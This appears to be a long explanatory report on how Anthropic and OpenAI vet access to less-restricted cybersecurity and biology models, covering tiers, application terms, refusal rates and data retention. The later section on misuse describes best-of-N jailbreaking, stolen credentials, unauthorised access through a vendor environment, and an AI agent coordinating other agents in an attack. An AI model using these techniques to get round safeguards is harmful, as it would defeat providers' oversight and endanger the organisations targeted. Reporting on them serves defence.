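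Red Team Access has limits that this test didn't reach. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks remain on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Organisations need Specialized Access to test flight systems, power grids or the networks that banks use to pay each other. Even a company that runs a power grid must show that it has authority to attack such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

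On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator of the organisation's account counts towards the user limit in the two higher tiers, whether or not they do security work. If the organisation goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. It can add only people who belong to the team named in its application. A laboratory could probably add a doctoral student who joins that team, but not a collaborator from another department.

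A laboratory on Anthropic's Team plan can get only Defense Access, which then applies to everyone on its plan. To give access to only some members, or to apply for a higher tier, the laboratory needs an Enterprise or API account.

### How the programme grew out of Project Glasswing

Anthropic began by choosing which organisations would get access. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave named partners the model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

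On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 partners and announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is reasonable when a model is scarce and dangerous, but it excludes nearly all independent researchers, because they look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had room for only about 200 organisations.

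Other security workers could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes as free and available only for the Opus and Sonnet models. The program had a single level of access, which covered some work that the lowest tier now excludes. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email admitting one customer on 2 September, Anthropic said it would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default. Since October, penetration testing and red teaming (simulated attacks) have required Red Team Access.

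The new programme offers individual researchers stronger models but puts tighter limits on offensive work. Anthropic lets existing members keep using their older models on the old terms and moves them to a new tier for the newer ones. A researcher admitted as an individual before October could still run a basic penetration test with an older Opus model, but would have only Defense Access on Opus 5.5.

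In August Anthropic also tried to reach more defenders by giving them a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that returns a list of flaws and proposed fixes. This helps companies protect their own code, but it doesn't help an outsider who examines another company's product.

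On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older verification programme into the current three tiers. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and didn't need new approval for the models they already used.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. ETV Bharat notes that the partner figure comes from a survey with only 33 reports, and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher, according to CNA. These results make a good case for giving strong models to organisations that scan their own systems. They don't show how much independent researchers would have found, because Glasswing didn't admit them.

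### OpenAI's path from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI admitted individuals to Trusted Access for Cyber from its February 2026 pilot, which offered them an automated identity check. It ran a separate, invitation-only programme for researchers and teams that needed more permissive models. In April OpenAI added higher tiers and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. It wrote that it wanted clear, objective criteria for access and did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview.

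OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, covers finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches. Red adds models trained specifically for security work and covers vulnerability research, security testing and exploit validation (confirming that an exploit works).

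At launch, Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, but left the model's own training unchanged. The model therefore still refused many requests that the filters no longer stopped. OpenAI measured this with a set of advanced requests, for example to bypass a login or to combine several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
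| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue made almost no difference. It may still be useful for malware analysis or code review, which the test didn't cover because OpenAI chose requests from the most sensitive end of the field. One of OpenAI's examples shows why it keeps such work in the higher tier. The user asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. A security tester might need this, but so would a thief who wants to take over someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Blue.

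OpenAI has released several models since August, and Blue loosens the safeguards on only some of them. In late November OpenAI listed the following:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
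| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The second row shows an advantage for people who work for an approved organisation. An employee with only Blue can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if their employer has approval for Red, while an independent researcher with Blue gets the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users generally.

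Even approval for Red doesn't guarantee access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model. OpenAI released it on 5 November to selected Red customers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI still required each organisation to get separate approval for the model, according to its help pages.

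OpenAI has reason to be careful with GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest risk level. It rated the previous specialist model one level lower. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the new model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote exploits for 166 with the same testing system.

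An organisation applies once for both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's review of whether the organisation is suitable. OpenAI then approves it for Blue, Red or both. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gives no target for how long the whole process should take.

After an organisation is approved, an administrator must turn Daybreak on for particular people or API projects before they can use it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users who sign in with ChatGPT must also switch on a Daybreak setting before sending a request. A user who forgets will get the ordinary refusals and may wrongly conclude that the tier doesn't cover the work.

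### What an individual can get from OpenAI now

OpenAI has given differing accounts of whether individuals can get access to Red. On 10 August it wrote that Blue and Red "are available for approved individuals and organizations conducting authorized work". Its later help pages say that Red is open only to approved business and enterprise organisations. According to those pages, individuals can't apply for Red directly or get it through the individual application, though "some individuals may have access as an exception".

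OpenAI may have tightened the rule after August, or the August sentence may have described the two tiers together without meaning that individuals could get both. The later pages are also more specific, so an applicant should rely on them.

An individual who applied in December 2026 could expect Daybreak Blue at most, provided they were an adult in a supported region and met the payment and account-security rules. Blue would reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra would keep its ordinary safeguards, and Blue wouldn't include any of the specialist models. Customers already approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber can keep using it for now, but OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027.

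Some researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). This objection is strong for tasks that open-weight models already do well, since a refusal by OpenAI then slows only the defender. It is weaker for tasks that only a model like GPT-6 Cyber can do, because releasing that model more widely would give attackers a capability they don't have.

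### A bug bounty hunter in both programmes

Suppose a researcher without an employer is studying a file-sharing program whose maker runs a bug bounty that allows outsiders to attack copies on their own computers. The researcher finds that a malformed file crashes the program, and now needs to know whether an attacker could use the crash to run code on someone else's machine. The crash may be only a nuisance, but if it can be used this way, the flaw is serious and the maker will probably pay much more for the report.

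With Anthropic, the researcher might begin with a public model, but the classifiers may interrupt an attempt to validate an exploit. The researcher could then apply for Defense Access as an individual. Anthropic treats independent bug bounty work as "internal use", which every tier covers, as long as the researcher follows the bounty's rules and isn't working for a client. Paid testing for a client would need further approval.

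Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", so the researcher could reasonably expect Claude to explain the crash, work out whether an attacker controls the data that causes it, and write a small test that reproduces it. Turning the crash into a reliable exploit looks more like "exploit development", which Anthropic reserves for Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't define exactly where validation stops and development begins, and this researcher's question falls close to that line. The safeguards may therefore block the final step, in which the researcher shows that outside code runs.

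The researcher would have an even harder time if the target were a live website. Testing a live site with the owner's permission is a form of authorised penetration testing, which also requires Red Team Access.

With OpenAI, the researcher would apply for Daybreak Blue and then choose GPT-6 Sol, because Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models. The model could help analyse the crash and check a possible patch. But OpenAI lists exploit validation under Red, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that Blue doesn't support determining whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited. The researcher should therefore expect a refusal earlier than with Anthropic, although neither company publishes a test of this exact task.

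Demonstrating a published flaw would be easier, since GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote such a demonstration in OpenAI's May comparison. The limits therefore most restrict people who discover new flaws, even though nobody has fixed those flaws yet.

ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused them all. Blue by itself doesn't loosen Astra's safeguards, so the researcher can't infer from these refusals what GPT-6 Sol would do.

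The researcher has a few ways around the problem:

- They could report the crash with the evidence they have and let the maker determine how serious it is. The maker may have a higher tier of access, but the researcher would have less control over the result and perhaps receive a smaller payment.
- They could write the exploit by hand or with an open-weight model.
- They could set up a testing firm and apply for Red Team Access, with a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name as evidence. The firm would also have to meet the tier's security requirements, which suit a company better than one person with a laptop.
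- They could join a firm that already has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lets partners such as Accenture and NCC Group use Blue or Red in work for their customers, but the partner keeps control of the model.

Someone who reports one or two flaws a year will probably choose the first option. Setting up a firm makes sense only for a researcher who often needs to write exploits.

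### Google, Microsoft and published admission numbers

Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, but Anthropic decides which of their cloud customers to admit to its programme. International Business Times names Google as a competitor for security customers but doesn't describe a Google programme for vetting them. This evidence doesn't show whether either company runs a comparable programme for its own models.

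OpenAI and Anthropic have published only rough figures for admissions:

| Programme | Published figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Roughly 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more | April and June 2026 |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Expansion to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams | April 2026 |
| Daybreak | "Thousands" of security professionals | November 2026 |

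OpenAI's April figure was the number of people it was expanding to, so it may not have admitted that many by then. The November figure, which The Vanguard USA reports, doesn't separate Blue from Red, or independent researchers from employees. Anthropic's help pages give no total for the Cyber Verification Program. Its Glasswing figures count organisations, each of which could have many users, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's counts of people.

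## Access programmes for biology

Individuals have fewer ways into the biology programmes than into the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI admits organisations and research teams, and Anthropic says its strongest model for biology is available to "vetted organizations". Neither company advertises a biology tier for individuals comparable to Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. A doctoral student or postdoc therefore usually needs an institution to apply, and a biologist without one will mostly have to use the public models.

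### What unverified biologists get

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, in June 2026, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry and had an older model answer instead. Anthropic said at the time that it was concerned well-resourced attackers would use its models for very risky research, and that the models had become better at real scientific work.

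In one example, Anthropic tested its models on the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of the Mythos class, which includes Fable, beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. A company developing a gene therapy needs such predictions, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

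Legitimate and harmful projects can also share many steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that skilled attackers exploit this overlap, and cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies say that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

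The broad block caught many harmless questions, and Anthropic narrowed it on 7 August. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should stop, described harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 switched to the weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions after the change.

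Patients, school pupils and doctors gained most from this. Anthropic lists interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology as examples of what now works. In September it specified that the 85% refers to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch, so working virologists may have noticed little difference. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

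The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier triggers. Anthropic hasn't published what share of the remaining interventions are mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier now misses. It says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

Most of the public complaints come from the AI industry. The backlash that pharmaphorum reported in June came from AI researchers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes no biologist either, but reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These complaints are weak evidence of how much research time biologists have lost. OpenAI provides more direct evidence by acknowledging that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers"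 whose work is beneficial.

The broad block affected biologists most. Anthropic defends it by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

When a biology question is flagged, the loss to the biologist now depends on which model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured 29.0% for Opus 5 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, so a biologist who expects to be flagged may do better to choose it from the start. However, the test isn't specific to biology, and Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards, which may stop some of the same questions.

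### Why providers want an institution

A security researcher can often show that they have permission to test a product without an employer's backing, because a bug bounty's published rules authorise anyone to test it. A CVE credit then shows skill. Biology has no close equivalent. Influenza has no owner who can authorise a stranger to study it, and a published paper shows that a person can do research but not what they plan to do next. An institution can vouch for the project and say who funds and supervises it.

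Institutions can also control the physical work. A harmful biological design becomes dangerous only when someone makes it, which takes a laboratory, materials and usually other people. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before it admits anyone to its special access programme for life scientists. A person working at home has no biosafety officer to name in an application. In many countries, pathogen licensing also restricts work on the most dangerous organisms to approved sites, which gives institutions a further advantage.

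Institutional controls provide less assurance for computational biology than for laboratory work. A doctoral student who designs proteins on a laptop may never enter a laboratory, and the university's biosafety staff may not know that the project exists. The institution's controls then add little beyond confirming that the student is enrolled. An unaffiliated researcher who does the same work presents much the same risk, but can't apply through an institution.

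An institution can also contain someone who means harm. Providers therefore ask about its internal controls and often narrow the grant to a named team or a described project. The main programmes differ in how they do this:

| Programme | What it opens | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's general models, for biology | Organisations |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Select institutions with a service agreement |
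| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's specialised life-science model | Eligible organisations worldwide, since September 2026 |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects | Qualified research teams and organisations worldwide |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Life-science professionals, apparently through organisations |

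The special access programme has no public application form. An institution has to ask its account representative at OpenAI for an application, so a laboratory whose university has no representative can't apply. OpenAI doesn't explain how this programme relates to the newer form for biology research, which any organisation can fill in.

### The terms of OpenAI's biology form

If a postdoc at a university applies to Trusted Access for Biology Research to use OpenAI's general models for a project on influenza vaccines, OpenAI asks for proof of the postdoc's identity, affiliation with the university, and authority to apply on its behalf. The university doesn't need an existing OpenAI account, because the application form accepts "N/A" in place of an account number.

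A postdoc could write most of the application but probably couldn't sign it, because the signatory declares that they have authority to bind the organisation and have obtained every internal approval. At a university, the signatory is usually a lawyer or someone in the contracts office. Even the principal investigator, who leads the laboratory, often can't sign. The postdoc therefore has to persuade an administrator who may know little about the research and gains nothing from it.

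OpenAI accepts a wide range of purposes. They include:

- biomedical research, clinical work and public health
- the development of treatments, vaccines and diagnostics
- genomics and computational biology
- biosafety work
- regulatory compliance
- "institutionally supervised scientific education"
- "life-sciences diligence", which would presumably cover an investment firm that wants to check a biotech company's claims

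Under the item on education, supervised students can qualify, not only established scientists. The form depends heavily on applicants having an institution. An experienced virologist between jobs would have no organisation to name, while an investment firm could fit the listed uses under the item on diligence.

The customer may use the access only for activities described in its approved application. If the postdoc's application described the influenza project, the approval doesn't cover a later side project on a different virus. The university would have to tell OpenAI that its answers had changed, and would be wise to wait for a reply before starting the new work. Failing to report such a change or giving false information is a material breach of the contract.

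#### Controls on insiders

The terms also cover how the organisation oversees its own members. They refer to misconduct policies and channels for reporting problems, such as anonymous reports or whistleblower protection. They list basic controls against insiders who misuse their legitimate access. OpenAI's examples are regular access reviews, separation of duties for privileged users, and background checks "where appropriate". The organisation must also name a lead who is responsible for insider threats and for actively overseeing use of the programme.

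A large drug company probably does all of this already. A university will have a misconduct policy, but it may never have reviewed who holds which login in an individual laboratory. The principal investigator could oversee the laboratory's use of the model, but the university's security office is better placed to monitor insider threats. A consultant with a one-person company would struggle most, because separation of duties and anonymous reporting both require more than one person.

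#### Notice within 24 hours

The organisation must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any actual or suspected unauthorised access, misuse or compromise, and of any violation of the terms. If a student notices on a Friday evening that someone else has used their login, the university can't wait until Monday to investigate before deciding whether to report it. A laboratory that joins should therefore tell every user whom to call, including at weekends.

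The deadline gives OpenAI a chance to cut off a stolen account before the thief learns much. It may also discourage students in the laboratory from admitting small mistakes to their supervisor, who has to pass them on. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the terms don't mention an appeal.

#### Who pays if something goes wrong

The indemnity is likely to worry a university's lawyers most. If a use of the organisation's access credentials violates the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI as a result, the organisation must defend OpenAI and cover the damages and reasonable legal fees. The clause overrides any conflicting term in the main contract and doesn't cap the amount. It covers "any use" of the credentials that violates the terms, which might include use by a thief.

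Government entities that can't lawfully agree to an indemnity are exempt. Some public universities may qualify, depending on the law that governs them, but private universities and charities won't. A small nonprofit with little insurance could reasonably decide that better answers about protein chemistry aren't worth an open-ended liability.

The arrangement does protect trainees in one way, because the indemnity binds the institution as the customer, so a postdoc doesn't personally promise to pay OpenAI's legal bills. An individual tier on the same terms would require that promise from one person, who probably couldn't keep it. OpenAI would need other safeguards to admit individuals, such as narrower access or closer monitoring.

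OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version on the form's web page. Changes normally take effect immediately, but they don't apply to past conduct. Continued use counts as acceptance, so the named lead should check the page from time to time.

### GPT-Rosalind

The biology form covers OpenAI's general models. Organisations have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable model for biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on 16 April as a preview for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. Individuals remained outside the programme.

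OpenAI requires organisations applying for GPT-Rosalind to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, to have governance and compliance controls that can prevent misuse, and to restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. These requirements matter more than they would for a general model, because trusted access is GPT-Rosalind's main safeguard.

The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, as well as the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit, so universities may also qualify. But OpenAI plainly designed the launch with large companies in mind. It named McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as partners that could help customers fit the model into their systems, and few university laboratories can hire a management consultancy for this.

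In early tests on LABBench2, which covers tasks such as searching the literature and designing laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat the public general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks. The largest gain was in molecular cloning, where the model had to design the DNA and enzymes for a complete procedure. It had no advantage on the other five tasks, so a researcher without access who mainly needed those would have lost little by using GPT-5.4.

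OpenAI also worked with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics on a test with unpublished RNA sequences. GPT-Rosalind predicted what given sequences would do and then generated new ones, and OpenAI compared its results with 57 earlier scores by human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for generation. Counting only the best of ten makes the model look better than a single attempt would. Even so, a small group without an expert would gain a great deal from results near this level.

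OpenAI released one part of the package, a life-science plugin for Codex, to everyone. The plugin connects a model to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. A student can use it with a general model to look up a protein's structure or search for published datasets. The general model's ordinary safeguards still apply, so the plugin is most useful for work outside dual-use topics.

### Rosalind Biodefense

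Academic teams have a better chance with Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI had launched by June 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated groups, mission-driven companies and "other qualified research teams". OpenAI sponsors their use of GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch what they build. It accepted qualified applicants from any country when the ordinary GPT-Rosalind programme served only US customers.

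The project matters more here than in the other programmes. OpenAI wants applications that help society prepare for outbreaks, such as models of how a disease spreads, early detection, and screening. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops software for companies that make DNA to order. The software examines what an ordered sequence would do, to catch dangerous designs that nobody has made before.

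The programme favours practical tools over basic research, so a university group with a plan for cheaper wastewater testing would fit this description well, but a postdoc who studies how influenza viruses attach to cells might not, even though the findings could eventually improve a vaccine. The phrase "research teams" might cover collaborators who don't share an employer, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't make this clear. It gives no sign that a single person could apply.

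At the same time, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI can help it choose between possible treatments and connect computer simulations with experiments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, also received access for its effort to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat.

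### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic took longer to open a route for biologists. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to enrol a small number of researchers from a range of life-science organisations and to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for them, while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards on. By September it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. In November it invited life-science researchers to apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

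Verified users get Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and looser biology safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, which may matter almost as much. In a 24-hour test of designing new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. For a biologist doing that task, the safeguards could easily matter more than the choice between the two models.

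Anthropic had two outside organisations test binders that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15% in the field. A laboratory that can afford to test 20 designs might therefore find about ten that work instead of two or three, if its own targets are no harder. Small academic groups would benefit most from access, because they can afford the fewest failed experiments.

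#### Whether an individual can apply

Anthropic has described eligible applicants in different ways. In September it wrote that Mythos 5.1 was for "vetted individuals and organizations", but that sentence also covered the cybersecurity programme, which does admit individuals. The same announcement said that only a set of US organisations had the model at that point. In its November description of Fable 5.2, Anthropic wrote that "teams" can apply for adjusted safeguards. On the sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, it promises to contact people if "your organization may be eligible".

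These statements suggest that admission is through an organisation. Anthropic hasn't announced that individuals can now apply for the biology programme on their own. Someone without an institution could still fill in the sign-up form, but planning a project around a positive reply would be risky.

According to secondary reports, the programme opened in beta in September with two kinds of grant: a standard one for a team, which Anthropic renews yearly, and a high-risk one for a single project, which it renews every six months. The same reports say that plans for individuals would follow. Anthropic's November descriptions of its models mention neither the grants nor the renewal periods, so applicants should confirm these terms with the company. If the reports are right, a doctoral student on a high-risk project would need several renewals before finishing a degree.

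Anthropic's free and discounted plans for laboratories don't bypass verification. Anthropic wrote in August that biologists and chemists would still have access only to its Opus-class models, and it says its free research credits don't cover non-public models.

#### A provider that does biology itself

Anthropic also does its own biological research. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, although a spokesperson said it isn't specifically for drug discovery. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company is "always balancing" developing medicines faster against the risk of misuse. Before Anthropic enrolled any outside biologists, its staff had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, by the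 company's estimate.

Anthropic decides which outside scientists may use a tool that gives its own scientists an advantage. Nothing suggests that it has turned anyone away for commercial reasons, and its safety concerns are plausible on their own. But a rejected applicant would more easily trust the decision if Anthropic published its biology criteria in as much detail as its cybersecurity criteria.

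### Specialised biological tools

Verifying users of Claude or GPT-Rosalind doesn't restrict access to the specialised AI tools that biologists use alongside them. Mythos 5.1 designed its protein binders with open-source design and folding software. Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1 to speed up seven open-source biology models, including the DNA sequence model Evo 2, by up to 2.5 times, and plans to publish the improvements. A researcher with no institution can download such tools and run them on rented computers.

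The researcher can't, however, download the general model's ability to do the whole job. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 chose where on a target a protein should bind, selected and ran the design tools, and recovered when a step failed. A skilled protein designer can do this by hand, though more slowly. Someone with less experience, whether a first-year student or a would-be attacker, may not be able to do it at all.

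Managed access would apply Shevlane's structured access to specialised tools. Developers would keep new tools on their own servers and vet users. This can't work for tools that are already public. For new tools, developers would have to weigh the safety gain against the loss to scientists who want to inspect the model, adapt it or run it on private data.

Access for researchers without an institution would depend on what evidence the developer accepted. Wybitul proposes verifying users only when their request would otherwise be refused. Under this approach, the developer of a protein-design tool might let anyone work on most enzymes and ask for credentials only when someone wanted to redesign a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. An unaffiliated researcher could then do most work without being verified, but might have no certificates to show for the rest. The developer could accept a reference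 from an established scientist instead, but that scientist would take on some of the responsibility that OpenAI's form now gives to an institution.

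## What admitted users must accept

Approved users of the cybersecurity programmes must accept conditions on how they use the models. Anthropic stores their prompts and answers, requires them to secure their accounts, and can withdraw access. OpenAI's conditions are similar. An independent researcher can meet the conditions for the lowest tiers, but some conditions for the higher tiers only make sense for an employer with an IT department.

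### Misuse that an identity check can't catch

An identity check shows who applied, but somebody else may use the account later. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its release to selected partners. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group got in partly because one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

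*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The weak point was apparently a supplier to Anthropic, so stricter checks on the partners probably wouldn't have helped.

Customers' accounts are also a target. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from enterprise customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many such attempts there were, or whether any of these customers belonged to a trusted access programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that such thefts are hard to spot because a thief's requests look ordinary when viewed individually.

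Providers can also detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a larger operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A filter that checks each request and then discards it could easily miss these patterns.

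### What providers store and who can read it

Anthropic requires data retention, the storage of prompts and answers, for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program unless their organisation has an exemption. On 9 June 2026 it introduced a 30-day retention rule for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. The rule changed nothing for individuals on the Pro and Max plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It mainly affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention. Anthropic had previously excluded such organisations from the cyber programme, stating on its April application form that they weren't eligible.

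For the organisations affected by the June rule, Anthropic describes these protections:

- Automated systems check the stored text, and by default no employee can read it.
- If the systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log that they can't alter records each access.
- Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

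Flagged text can therefore stay on Anthropic's servers for longer, and Anthropic gives no upper limit. Security researchers routinely write about exploits and malware, so a person is probably more likely to read their work than other customers' work. The cyber programme requires human review of flagged text by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such review, so most customers who use Claude through it can't join.

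OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. It keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or a risk of harm requires it. Organisations can apply for zero data retention, but OpenAI can exclude particular models from it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, it can notify a customer in writing, then store requests that its classifiers flag and have staff read them.

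### Confidential research data

Retention is a problem for anyone who has promised to keep data private. A researcher who has found an unpatched flaw may not want a description of it on another company's servers for a month. A university laboratory may hold patient records or a company's source code under an agreement that restricts who can see them.

Large companies raised the same problem with Anthropic. To add Anthropic as a company that stores their data, they had to notify their own customers and change contracts. Many also have rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. According to Help Net Security, these customers accepted the need for review but objected to Anthropic's staff doing it. Anthropic had expected resistance and admitted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic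 introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and in late November it released an early version. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers for 30 days in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the data for about 15 minutes at a time.
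3. If the software finds signs of misuse, it alerts the customer's security team. The alert itself contains no prompts or answers, but the team can look up the conversations in its own storage.
4. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the data. The customer decides what to do.

Anthropic doesn't charge for this, although the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The arrangement largely removes the confidentiality problem for a bank whose staff are already cleared to read the data, but it also leaves the customer to judge whether misuse has occurred. In a laboratory of six people, the person who reads the alerts may be the one who caused them. Anthropic would know that something had happened but would have to trust the laboratory's explanation.

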